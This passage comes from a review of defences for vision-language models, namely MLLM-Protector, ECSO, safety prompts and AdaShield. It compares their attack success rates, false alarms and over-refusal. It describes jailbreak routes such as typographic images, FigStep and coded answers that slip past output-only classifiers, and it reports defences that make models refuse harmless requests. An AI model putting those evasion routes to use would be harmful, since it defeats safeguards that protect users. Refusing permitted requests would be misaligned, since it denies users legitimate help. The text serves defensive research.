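where $a^{i,t}_{\text{acc}}$ is token $t$ of the harmless answer, $a^{i,<t}$ is the part of the corrected answer before that token, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The loss falls as the corrector gives more probability to each token of the harmless answer, having read the question and the harmful answer. Pi and colleagues train both models with LoRA for three epochs on eight GPUs.

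The detector trains on about 370,000 answers. About 300,000 come from SafeRLHF, the text dataset from the retraining experiment. Another 20,000 come from Safe-Harm-10K, a set of about 10,000 questions that ChatGPT wrote for this project, each with an acceptable and a harmful answer. The remaining 50,000 are conversations from LLaVA's training data, all labelled harmless, which Pi and colleagues included so that the detector would not flag ordinary conversations. The corrector trains only on SafeRLHF and Safe-Harm-10K.

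To create Safe-Harm-10K, Pi and colleagues showed ChatGPT two examples at a time and asked for three more. The examples covered hate speech, physical harm, malware, pornography, fraud and privacy. One of the harmful examples explains how to pirate films and music without getting caught, then adds that the writer strongly discourages it. Examples like this should train the detector to flag harmful instructions even when they come with a disclaimer.

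The acceptable answers in the examples are all refusals. If ChatGPT followed that pattern, Safe-Harm-10K contains few answers that discuss a dangerous subject helpfully, such as advice on how to spot a fraud. The detector could then learn to classify answers on these subjects as harmless only if they are refusals, unless SafeRLHF supplies enough counterexamples. The corrector is trained only to rewrite harmful answers, so its training data has no examples of a harmless answer left unchanged.

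### Results on harmful requests

The table gives LLaVA-7B's attack success rate (ASR) without and with MLLM-Protector on six of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios. The last row is the average of those six. ChatGPT judged the answers, and the rates are rounded to whole percentages.

| Scenario | Text only | SD image | OCR image | SD+OCR image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5 → 0 | 23 → 4 | 79 → 2 | 77 → 0 |
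| Hate speech | 4 → 1 | 17 → 3 | 40 → 0 | 48 → 3 |
| Malware | 26 → 7 | 20 → 2 | 66 → 7 | 70 → 9 |
| Fraud | 9 → 6 | 20 → 5 | 73 → 5 | 67 → 8 |
| Pornography | 19 → 14 | 12 → 10 | 53 → 7 | 53 → 42 |
| Privacy violation | 11 → 11 | 13 → 12 | 55 → 19 | 51 → 17 |
| Average | 12 → 6 | 17 → 6 | 61 → 7 | 61 → 13 |

MLLM-Protector cut the average ASR over these six scenarios from 61.09% to 6.70% with OCR images and from 61.13% to 13.12% with SD+OCR images. On FigStep, the other benchmark of requests written in images, it cut the ASR from 79.33% to 6.33%. FigStep is a useful second test because the detector's training data, Safe-Harm-10K, covers five of the six scenarios in the table.

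MLLM-Protector helped less where LLaVA was already fairly safe. It repaired 89% of the harmful answers with OCR images, but only about half with text alone. About 6% of the final answers were still harmful with OCR images, SD images, and text alone. LLaVA refuses the most blatant text requests, so its harmful answers to text may be milder and harder to detect. The judge could also have wrongly labeled some of the remaining 6% as harmful.

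Pornography was the main exception. The ASR fell to 7.34% with OCR images, but only from 53.21% to 42.20% with SD+OCR images, although both image types contain the same written phrase. Without this scenario, the final SD+OCR average would be 7.3%.

ECSO struggled with the same questions, perhaps because both methods check answers for harm, while the judge may also penalize any engagement with the question. This does not explain why OCR images gave such a different result. MLLM-Protector also did little for pornography with text alone or with SD images, so the 7.34% is the exception.

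Pi and colleagues also tested the other seven scenarios. With SD+OCR images, the ASR fell from 62.50% to 10.42% for physical harm and from an already low 15.57% to 11.36% for economic harm. In the five scenarios about professional advice and politics, the average ASR fell from 98.6% to 47.8%. ECSO had almost no effect on these five with LLaVA-1.5-7B. MLLM-Protector doesn't depend on the VLM's own refusals, so it can add caution that is missing from the VLM's responses.

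The detector's caution is uneven. The ASR with SD+OCR images fell to 24.18% for political lobbying but only to 78.44% for financial advice and 75.38% for health. Much of this financial and health advice counts as unsafe because it lacks a disclaimer, and Safe-Harm-10K does not train the detector to notice that. The detector may have learned some of its caution about politics from SafeRLHF, since the failed retraining on the same dataset cut LLaVA's ASR on political lobbying from 96.73% to 19.61%.

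### How often the detector is wrong

Pi and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on SafeRLHF and on their own set of image questions. The harmless half of that set contains ordinary conversations about pictures, and the harmful half contains answers to malicious requests. They also trained detectors based on smaller and larger language models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each detector flagged and the percentage of harmless answers that it passed, as the paper labels them.

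| Detector built on | SafeRLHF, harmful flagged | SafeRLHF, harmless passed | Image questions, harmful flagged | Image questions, harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.12B) | 80.59 | 84.22 | 98.20 | 81.63 |
| Pythia (1.4B) | 81.12 | 87.91 | 99.72 | 84.39 |
| OpenLLaMA (3B) | 81.97 | 88.43 | 99.86 | 84.94 |
| LLaMA (7B) | 82.40 | 88.20 | 100.00 | 86.88 |

Larger models made only slightly better detectors. GPT-2 is 25 times smaller than OpenLLaMA-3B, and its average accuracy was less than 3 points lower on both sets. An operator short of memory could probably use a much smaller detector.

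On the image questions, the 3B detector's average accuracy of 92.4% sounds good, but half of those answers were harmful. Most services would see far fewer. If a share $\pi$ of answers is harmful, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$P = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 answers are harmful. With $s = 0.9986$, the detector catches essentially all 10. It also flags 15.06% of the 990 harmless answers, or about 149, so only 10 of the 159 flags (about 6%) are correct. On the test set, where half of the answers were harmful, about 87% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

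Mishra and colleagues collected 41,944 answers that seven open models gave to text prompts. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. At that rate, about 20% of the 3B detector's flags would be correct.

Mishra and colleagues found similar problems with existing guards. When Llama Guard 3 read both the prompt and the answer, 17% of its flags were correct, and it caught 45% of the harmful answers. After they trained it on their own data, those figures rose to 75% and 88%. When the trained version read only the prompt, just 7% of its flags were correct, which supports Pi and colleagues' decision to judge answers.

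### Why ordinary scores barely fell

With MLLM-Protector, LLaVA-7B's score on GQA fell only from 62.0 to 60.8, and its score on MM-Vet rose from 30.5 to 30.9. These changes are surprisingly small for a detector that flags 15% of harmless answers. If it flagged 15% of the correct answers and the corrector made all of them wrong, the scores would drop to about 52.7 and 25.9.

The GQA result seems unlikely to come from the corrector returning most harmless answers unchanged. The corrector would have to preserve about 87% of the correct answers it receives, but it has no access to the image and was trained only to replace harmful answers.

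Another possibility is that the detector rarely flags short answers. GQA's questions about everyday scenes often need only a word or two, and the detector is unlikely to mistake "yes" or "red" for harm. But the score on MM-Vet did not fall either, and MM-Vet requires free-form answers, much like the conversations in Pi and colleagues' test.

The simplest explanation is that the paper has swapped the two accuracies for image questions. If so, the detector passes 99.86% of harmless answers and catches 84.94% of harmful ones. Harmless answers should be easier to classify, because the detector trained on 50,000 harmless conversations from LLaVA's data. As reported, the figures also imply that even the tiny GPT-2 detector catches 98% of harmful answers but flags 18% of ordinary chat about pictures, which is hard to explain.

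With a swap, the detector in the base-rate example would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 harmful answers out of 1,000 and wrongly flag only one or two of the 990 harmless ones, so about 86% of its flags would be correct. The swap is an inference from the other results and contradicts the paper's labels.

Even if the figures are swapped, false alarms would remain a problem on sensitive subjects. In SafeRLHF, where the questions are malicious, the detector wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless answers, or 18% if the labels are swapped there too. GQA and MM-Vet contain few questions like these, so their scores are weak evidence of how MLLM-Protector would treat a user who asks how a common fraud works in order to avoid it.

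Pi and colleagues released the corrector and two sizes of detector, and they suggest using the detector instead of GPT-4 to evaluate answers. Using it to evaluate MLLM-Protector itself would work poorly, because the detector would approve the answers it had already let through.

### What the answer alone does not reveal

Some answers are harmful only because of the question or the picture. Suppose a user photographs two bottles of medicine and asks whether it is safe to take them together. If the VLM wrongly answers "Yes, that should be fine", the detector receives only that reassuring sentence and does not trigger the corrector. Even if it did, the corrector could not identify the medicines from the text question.

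Tests built around such combinations need a judge with more information. *Compositional Unalignment* gives its judge the image, the request and the answer, and the judge decides whether the answer shows awareness of the specific danger. An answer that addresses only the innocent surface meaning of the request counts as missing the harm. MLLM-Protector's detector could not apply this standard, however well trained, because it receives only the answer, which may contain nothing beyond that surface meaning.

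A user can also hide harmful content on purpose by asking the model to answer in coded words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, notes that coded language and metaphors can evade a classifier that checks only the output but are easier to identify when the classifier also checks the input.

Missing context can cause false alarms too. A VLM might describe a violent news photograph, translate a threatening letter for the person who received it, or quote a scam message while explaining the warning signs. Each answer contains alarming words for a harmless reason, which may appear only in the question.

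An advantage of MLLM-Protector's detector is that, unlike ECSO's self-check, it receives only text, so an adversarial image cannot affect it directly. To evade it, an attacker would have to make the VLM write a harmful answer that looks harmless, which should be harder than just making the VLM comply with a harmful request.

Giving the detector the question would be a small change, since the training data already includes a question for each answer. It would not help much with MM-SafetyBench, where the text is deliberately neutral, but it should help with coded answers and scam warnings. The medicine example would still require a detector that takes the picture as input.

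### Rewriting compared with refusing

A simpler system would replace every flagged answer with a fixed sentence such as "Sorry, I can not answer this question". Pi and colleagues reject this because the replies would be inconsistent and unpleasant for users. A corrector can instead mention the subject, explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps offer something useful. If the detector flags a harmless answer, the corrected reply might still give the user some of the information.

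How often that happens depends on what the corrector has learned. The acceptable answers in the examples for Safe-Harm-10K decline and give a short reason, so on those topics the corrector may mostly write polite refusals. These are more useful than a stock sentence to someone who wants to know why the system refused, but not to someone whose harmless question triggered a false alarm. ECSO can write a new answer from a caption of the image, whereas the corrector has only the question and what the first answer said about the image.

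Unlike a fixed refusal, the corrector may also leave some of the harm in place. Any estimate of this risk depends on the doubtful accuracy figures. If the detector catches 99.86% of harmful answers, fixed refusals would cut LLaVA-7B's ASR with OCR images from 61.09% to about 0.1%, compared with 6.70% with the corrector. Nearly all of the remaining harm would then come from the corrector, and an operator who cared mainly about safety would do better without it.

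If the detector catches only about 85% of harmful answers, replacing the flagged ones with a fixed refusal would leave an ASR of about 9%. The actual ASR was slightly lower, so the detector must have caught at least 89% of the harmful answers to OCR images, and the corrector could have made only a few mistakes. To separate the detector's misses from the corrector's mistakes, researchers would need to count how many of the remaining harmful answers the detector had flagged.

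## How the two remedies perform outside their own papers

Most of the evidence for ECSO and MLLM-Protector comes from the groups that built them. Other groups have since tested both, usually to show that a defence of their own works better, so they had more reason to tune their own method than these two. Their results also conflict. On the same model and benchmark, one group found that ECSO repaired 6% of harmful answers and another found 66%.

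### A safety prompt compared with MLLM-Protector

Liu and colleagues, who built MM-SafetyBench, put before each question one sentence telling LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse anything unsafe, harmful or malicious and to explain why. In an appendix, they compare this prompt with MLLM-Protector on SD+OCR images. The table gives the ASR for eight of the 13 scenarios and the average for all 13.

| Scenario | No remedy | MLLM-Protector | Safety prompt |
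|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.32 | 0.00 | 5.15 |
| Economic harm | 15.57 | 11.36 | 0.00 |
| Pornography | 53.21 | 42.20 | 11.93 |
| Privacy violation | 51.08 | 16.55 | 2.88 |
| Political lobbying | 96.73 | 24.18 | 30.07 |
| Government decisions | 99.33 | 29.53 | 46.98 |
| Financial advice | 100.00 | 78.44 | 44.91 |
| Health consultation | 100.00 | 75.38 | 25.69 |
| Average of all 13 | 72.14 | 26.11 | 17.08 |

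The prompt did better in eight scenarios, MLLM-Protector did better in four, and they tied on hate speech. Over the eight clearly harmful scenarios, the average ASR was 5.1% with the prompt and 12.6% with MLLM-Protector. Pornography accounts for almost half of that gap.

This is a new test of the prompt, but probably not of MLLM-Protector. The MLLM-Protector figures match Pi and colleagues' own to the second decimal place, which a separate run would be unlikely to reproduce. Two of them also look wrong. The 11.36% for economic harm is impossible with that scenario's 122 questions, but it equals 5 of 44, and the malware scenario has 44 questions. The 75.38% for health is impossible with 109 questions, but it equals 98 of 130, and the legal scenario has 130. The prompt's lead on economic harm and health is therefore uncertain.

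The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless requests the prompt made LLaVA refuse. Liu and colleagues also found that the prompt helped other VLMs less, which they attribute to those models being worse at following instructions.

### Both remedies in one test

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, tested ECSO and MLLM-Protector on three VLMs from 2023. They also tested AdaShield, which adds a defensive prompt. Their own defence, ESIII, overlays an optimised image on the user's picture and puts safety instructions before the text. Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human judgements of harm, labelled the answers.

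In the table, "answered" is the percentage of harmless requests that the model accepted. For this and for MM-Vet, higher is better.

| Model and remedy | MM-SafetyBench ASR | Harmless answered | VLGuard ASR | Harmless answered | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.30 | 95.59 | 73.33 | 98.02 | 36.8 |
| with ECSO | 73.50 | 94.38 | 73.21 | 97.87 | 35.0 |
| with MLLM-Protector | 56.21 | 94.52 | 61.72 | 97.65 | 36.3 |
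| with AdaShield | 12.84 | 66.14 | 45.82 | 96.58 | 36.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | 72.92 | 94.02 | 47.25 | 99.20 | 14.8 |
| with ECSO | 70.05 | 92.78 | 46.85 | 98.41 | 7.8 |
| with MLLM-Protector | 59.67 | 86.12 | 45.12 | 98.73 | 10.4 |
| with AdaShield | 5.92 | 53.66 | 5.37 | 78.98 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85 | 97.14 | 56.81 | 97.85 | 47.9 |
| with ECSO | 79.94 | 97.11 | 56.81 | 97.67 | 41.2 |
| with MLLM-Protector | 73.21 | 95.48 | 55.56 | 97.31 | 42.5 |
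| with AdaShield | 3.98 | 36.73 | 7.71 | 95.70 | 40.4 |

Both remedies did far worse on MM-SafetyBench than in their own papers. ECSO repaired 4% to 13% of the harmful answers, while Gou and colleagues had reported 65% on Qwen-VL-Chat with SD+OCR images. MLLM-Protector repaired 18% to 28%, while Pi and colleagues' figures imply 79% on LLaVA-7B. ESIII reduced the attack success rate on the same benchmark to between 2% and 5%.

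ECSO and MLLM-Protector let most harmless requests through. ECSO never lowered the share answered by more than 1.3 percentage points, and MLLM-Protector lowered it by less than 2 points in five of the six comparisons. AdaShield blocked many more attacks, but Qwen-VL-Chat with AdaShield answered barely a third of the harmless requests in the MM-SafetyBench column. ECSO's small effect on harmless requests counts only modestly in its favour, because a remedy that rarely intervenes would block few of them anyway.

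The MLLM-Protector paper reports that its detector flags 15% of harmless answers about images. If the corrector had turned all of those into refusals, the share of questions answered should have fallen by about 15 points. The drops measured outside the paper were much smaller, which supports the suspicion that the paper swapped its two accuracy figures. The drops could also be small because rewritten answers still counted as answers.

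The MM-Vet scores are harder to reconcile with earlier results. ECSO lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's score by 6.7 points here. In Gou and colleagues' test, its self-check flagged ten of MM-Vet's 218 questions, which could have lowered the score by at most 4.6 points, even if every new answer were wrong. Either the check flagged more questions this time, or the scores vary considerably between runs. Qwen-VL-Chat's score for reading text in pictures fell from 36.4 to 25.2, as one would expect if captions left out printed details.

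Hao and colleagues may not have run ECSO as Gou and colleagues designed it. They describe it as relying on an auxiliary language model, but the original uses the same VLM for every step.

Their timings raise the same doubt. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average harmless request from MM-SafetyBench took 1.81 seconds with no remedy, 3.11 with MLLM-Protector and 4.13 with ECSO. Harmful requests took 9.45, 15.24 and 19.02 seconds. ECSO's self-check should produce only a yes or a no, but ECSO added 2.32 seconds to the average harmless request, more than the model took to write the original answer. Either many harmless requests went on to the caption step or the model wrote much more than one word during the check. The ETA paper found a much smaller delay on ordinary questions.

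A defence that makes the model refuse at once can save time, because refusals are short. With AdaShield, harmful requests took 2.36 seconds on average. ECSO and MLLM-Protector cannot save time this way because both run only after the model has produced its first answer.

Hao and colleagues' results also complicate the case for a simple safety prompt. When they used only ESIII's text instructions, LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 78.30% to 67.34%, a much smaller drop than Liu and colleagues found with their single-sentence prompt on the 7B model. Wording could explain some of the difference. Hao and colleagues recommend, among other instructions, telling the model to follow requests strictly unless they are explicitly malicious, which could let through a request when only the image is harmful.

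### ECSO on older and newer models

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ECSO, ETA and its own defence on seven VLMs. According to the paper, ETA uses the image encoder CLIP to look for unsafe images and then adds a safety prefix to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The MM-SafetyBench results are for SD+OCR images, and "repaired" is the share of originally unsafe answers to those images that ECSO removed.

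| Model | MM-SafetyBench, without → with ECSO | Repaired | With ETA | SPA-VL, without → with ECSO | FigStep, without → with ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.46 → 15.89 | 61 | 15.83 | 46.04 → 23.40 | 58.6 → 37.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.01 → 13.81 | 66 | 11.67 | 40.75 → 15.47 | 61.6 → 15.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 37.20 → 15.54 | 58 | 13.81 | 46.79 → 28.68 | 47.4 → 41.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 21.79 → 14.94 | 31 | 7.32 | 27.55 → 19.62 | 22.6 → 16.6 |
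| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 30.18 → 25.86 | 14 | 10.48 | 23.02 → 17.69 | 49.4 → 37.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.76 → 25.34 | 15 | 10.60 | 15.85 → 13.56 | 45.2 → 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 19.17 → 16.78 | 12 | 3.99 | 7.17 → 6.58 | 41.6 → 35.2 |

The 61% for LLaVA-1.5-7B is fairly close to the 73% that Gou and colleagues' figures give for the same images. But the 66% for LLaVA-1.5-13B contradicts the 6% that follows from Hao and colleagues' table.

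The five scenarios about professional advice and politics, where ECSO barely works, cannot explain a gap this large. Suppose that Hao and colleagues averaged all 13 scenarios, that LLaVA-1.5-13B failed 98% of the time on those five, and that ECSO repaired nothing there. The other eight scenarios would then have averaged an ASR of about 66%. If ECSO had repaired 73% of the harmful answers in those eight, the overall ASR would have fallen from 78% to about 49%, not to 73.5%. The judging standards clearly differed, because LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR with no remedy is 78% in one study and 41% in the other. If Beaver-dam-7B flags many answers that ECSO's self-check passes, ECSO will look weak under that judge. A different version of ECSO would also produce such a gap, and the published figures do not show which explanation is right.

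In Zhu and colleagues' results, ECSO repaired about 60% of unsafe answers on the three oldest models but only 12% to 15% on the last three, which date from 2024. Newer models may already refuse blatant requests. Their remaining unsafe answers would then mostly be ones they do not recognise as harmful, so their self-check would miss them. ETA still cut Llama 3.2 Vision's rate of unsafe answers to 4%, so these answers could be repaired, though this may have required a checker other than the model itself.

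The numbers behind this pattern have some problems. FigStep has 500 images, so a single run can only give multiples of 0.2%. ECSO's 37.5% on LLaVA-NeXT is not one, though it could be an average of several runs. Zhu and colleagues also give ETA's result for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench as 15.83% in one table and 15.89%, which is ECSO's figure, in another. They may have taken some ECSO rows from the ETA paper, so the two papers should count as at most one test.

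ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate only from 97.5% to 95.0% on a set of images optimised to draw out harmful answers. This is not surprising, since ECSO's check and caption both still use the image. Fixed test sets like this one do not measure how well a remedy would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

ECSO only slightly reduced the LLaVA models' performance on ordinary questions. On MMBench, the 7B model's score fell by 0.8 points and the 13B model's by 1.9. These drops are closer to Gou and colleagues' findings than to the large MM-Vet losses in *Tit-for-Tat*.

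### Doubtful figures for Qwen3-VL

The main source for a VLM from 2025 is the Risk Awareness Injection paper. Wang and colleagues report that ECSO lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average ASR on the JailBreakV-28K benchmark only from 18.81% to 18.16%. On four other models, it fell by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

Such a small benefit would be plausible on this benchmark because much of the disguise is in the text, which remains when the image is removed. If the disguised text gets past a model's safeguards with the image, it will do so again without it. All of the paper's tests also use a strict system prompt, which makes the baseline unusual.

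However, this result is doubtful because the ratios in the paper's MM-SafetyBench table are implausibly constant. The table cannot support any conclusion about ECSO. Every legible ECSO figure for DeepSeek-VL and LLaVA-1.6 is 0.92 times the figure with no defence. For illegal activity with OCR images, DeepSeek-VL goes from 41.04% to 37.76% and LLaVA-1.6 from 73.20% to 67.34%. That scenario has 97 questions, and 67.34% of them would be 65.3, which is not a whole number.

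The paper's figures for ordinary abilities have a similar problem. For nine of the 11 MME scores, the paper reports exactly the same drop under ECSO on Qwen3-VL as on LLaVA-1.6. The counting score, for example, falls by 6.46 points on each model, from 173.33 to 166.87 on Qwen3-VL and from 133.33 to 126.87 on LLaVA-1.6. The JailBreakV-28K results show no fixed ratio, but they are still weak evidence that ECSO fails on current models.

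Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested MLLM-Protector, so the comparisons here don't show how it performs on VLMs released after 2023.

### The safety paradox

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ask why VLMs seem so easy to attack when simple defences seem to stop nearly all attacks. They suspect that the defences cause too many refusals and that the tests measure success badly.

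To check for over-refusal, Guo and colleagues asked defended models to describe harmless pictures from VLGuard. They also sent MM-SafetyBench's questions without the images that contained the harmful phrase. Models tuned on VLGuard and models using AdaShield often refused both kinds of request. Some of the questions make little sense without their images, so they looked mainly at how much each defence raised the refusal rate.

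Hao and colleagues' results suggest that neither ECSO nor MLLM-Protector refuses many plainly harmless requests. But outside researchers have not yet tested either remedy on borderline requests, where over-refusal is most likely.

The criticism of evaluation methods applies more widely. Guo and colleagues compared keyword matching with Llama Guard using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance:

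$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge assigned harmful labels independently at its own rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Most of the values were near zero or negative.

When a defence leaves few harmful answers, two judges can have a low $\kappa$ and still agree about how well the defence works. Suppose each judge calls two of 100 answers harmful, with none in common. They agree on 96 answers and report the same ASR of 2%, yet $\kappa$ is about −0.02. A low $\kappa$ is a more serious problem for undefended models, where many answers are harmful and the judges should often flag the same ones.

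A sham defence shows more clearly how keyword matching can fail. Guo and colleagues told three VLMs to answer each question and then say "I'm sorry". The measured attack success rate on FigStep fell to nearly zero, and the measured refusal rate on MM-Vet's harmless questions rose from zero to almost 100%. InternVL2's accuracy on MM-Vet fell only slightly, so that model was still answering.

Gou et al. and Pi et al. avoided this problem by using GPT-4 or ChatGPT to judge the answers. Wang et al. did not, because their procedure counts any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe before a language model evaluates the rest.

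### Whether a VLM can judge its own safety

Guo and colleagues also doubt that a VLM is reliable enough to act as the detector, its role in ECSO. They plotted models' internal features for safe and unsafe instructions. The two groups separated clearly in the text-only backbones and mostly separated in the VLMs without an image, but they overlapped when the input included an image.

This evidence is about judging requests, but ECSO's self-check judges the finished answer. In Gou and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5-7B judged safety much more accurately when its input included the answer as well as the request, so a VLM can fail to detect the danger in a request and still detect it in its own answer.

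That test was easy, though, and the doubt looks justified on VLGuard. Gou and colleagues' own training experiment suggested that the check misses many harmful answers there. Hao and colleagues found that ECSO left Qwen-VL-Chat's ASR on VLGuard unchanged and lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's by only 0.12 points. Self-checking seems to work when an answer is openly criminal or violent, but to work much less well on VLGuard's more varied requests.

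Guo and colleagues propose having a text-only language model screen requests before the VLM answers. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse only 0.7% of the requests in VLSafe, which are openly harmful. Llama 3.1 70B failed to refuse only 2.8% of those in FigStep when a system prompt named the kind of harm to expect. The FigStep result is odd because FigStep puts the harm in the image, and the usual text looks innocent. Unless the researchers gave the model the harmful question in words, it was refusing innocent text and would presumably refuse the same text with a harmless picture.

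### What a caption can miss

Guo and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B caption the picture and added the caption to the request, to give the text-only models some access to the picture. This resembles ECSO's last step, but without the safety instruction or the query-aware wording. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse, without and with the caption.

| Text-only model | MM-SafetyBench, OCR | MM-SafetyBench, SD+OCR | VLGuard, harmless image and unsafe request |
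|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.9 → 49.7 | 58.7 → 55.3 | 20.4 → 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.3 → 56.7 | 41.8 → 58.6 | 11.1 → 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 → 38.3 | 80.1 → 47.0 | 79.6 → 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.6 → 86.7 | 85.5 → 79.6 | 73.3 → 74.7 |

Captions helped Llama 3.1 8B a lot but hardly helped the 70B model. In the last column, the request is openly harmful and the caption describes a harmless picture. Adding the caption still made Mistral and Qwen2.5 refuse less often by this count. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 often declined in words that their keyword list did not include, so the true drop in its refusals is probably smaller. The results still suggest that turning an image into text does not reliably restore refusals, even in language models with strong safety training.

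Captions can also introduce harm. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL for a neutral description of a meme, its explanation repeated a racially biased and false account of history. ECSO would include such a caption in the final prompt.

The hardest cases for both remedies are those in SIUO, where the danger comes from combining the text and the picture. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a friend sitting on the outside of a balcony railing and asks how to make the pose more dramatic. If the VLM suggests leaning back and looking at the skyline, the friend could fall.

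As with the medicine bottles, MLLM-Protector's detector would receive only the harmless-sounding answer. ECSO's self-check also uses the picture and could detect the danger, but it relies on the same model that has just missed it. If the check did flag the answer, the caption would have to mention which side of the railing the friend is on. With only "a woman posing on a balcony" as the caption, the new answer would be as dangerous as the first.

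None of the comparisons here tested ECSO or MLLM-Protector on SIUO. Good results on other benchmarks are a poor predictor of results on SIUO, as Lee and colleagues' training with VLGuard showed.
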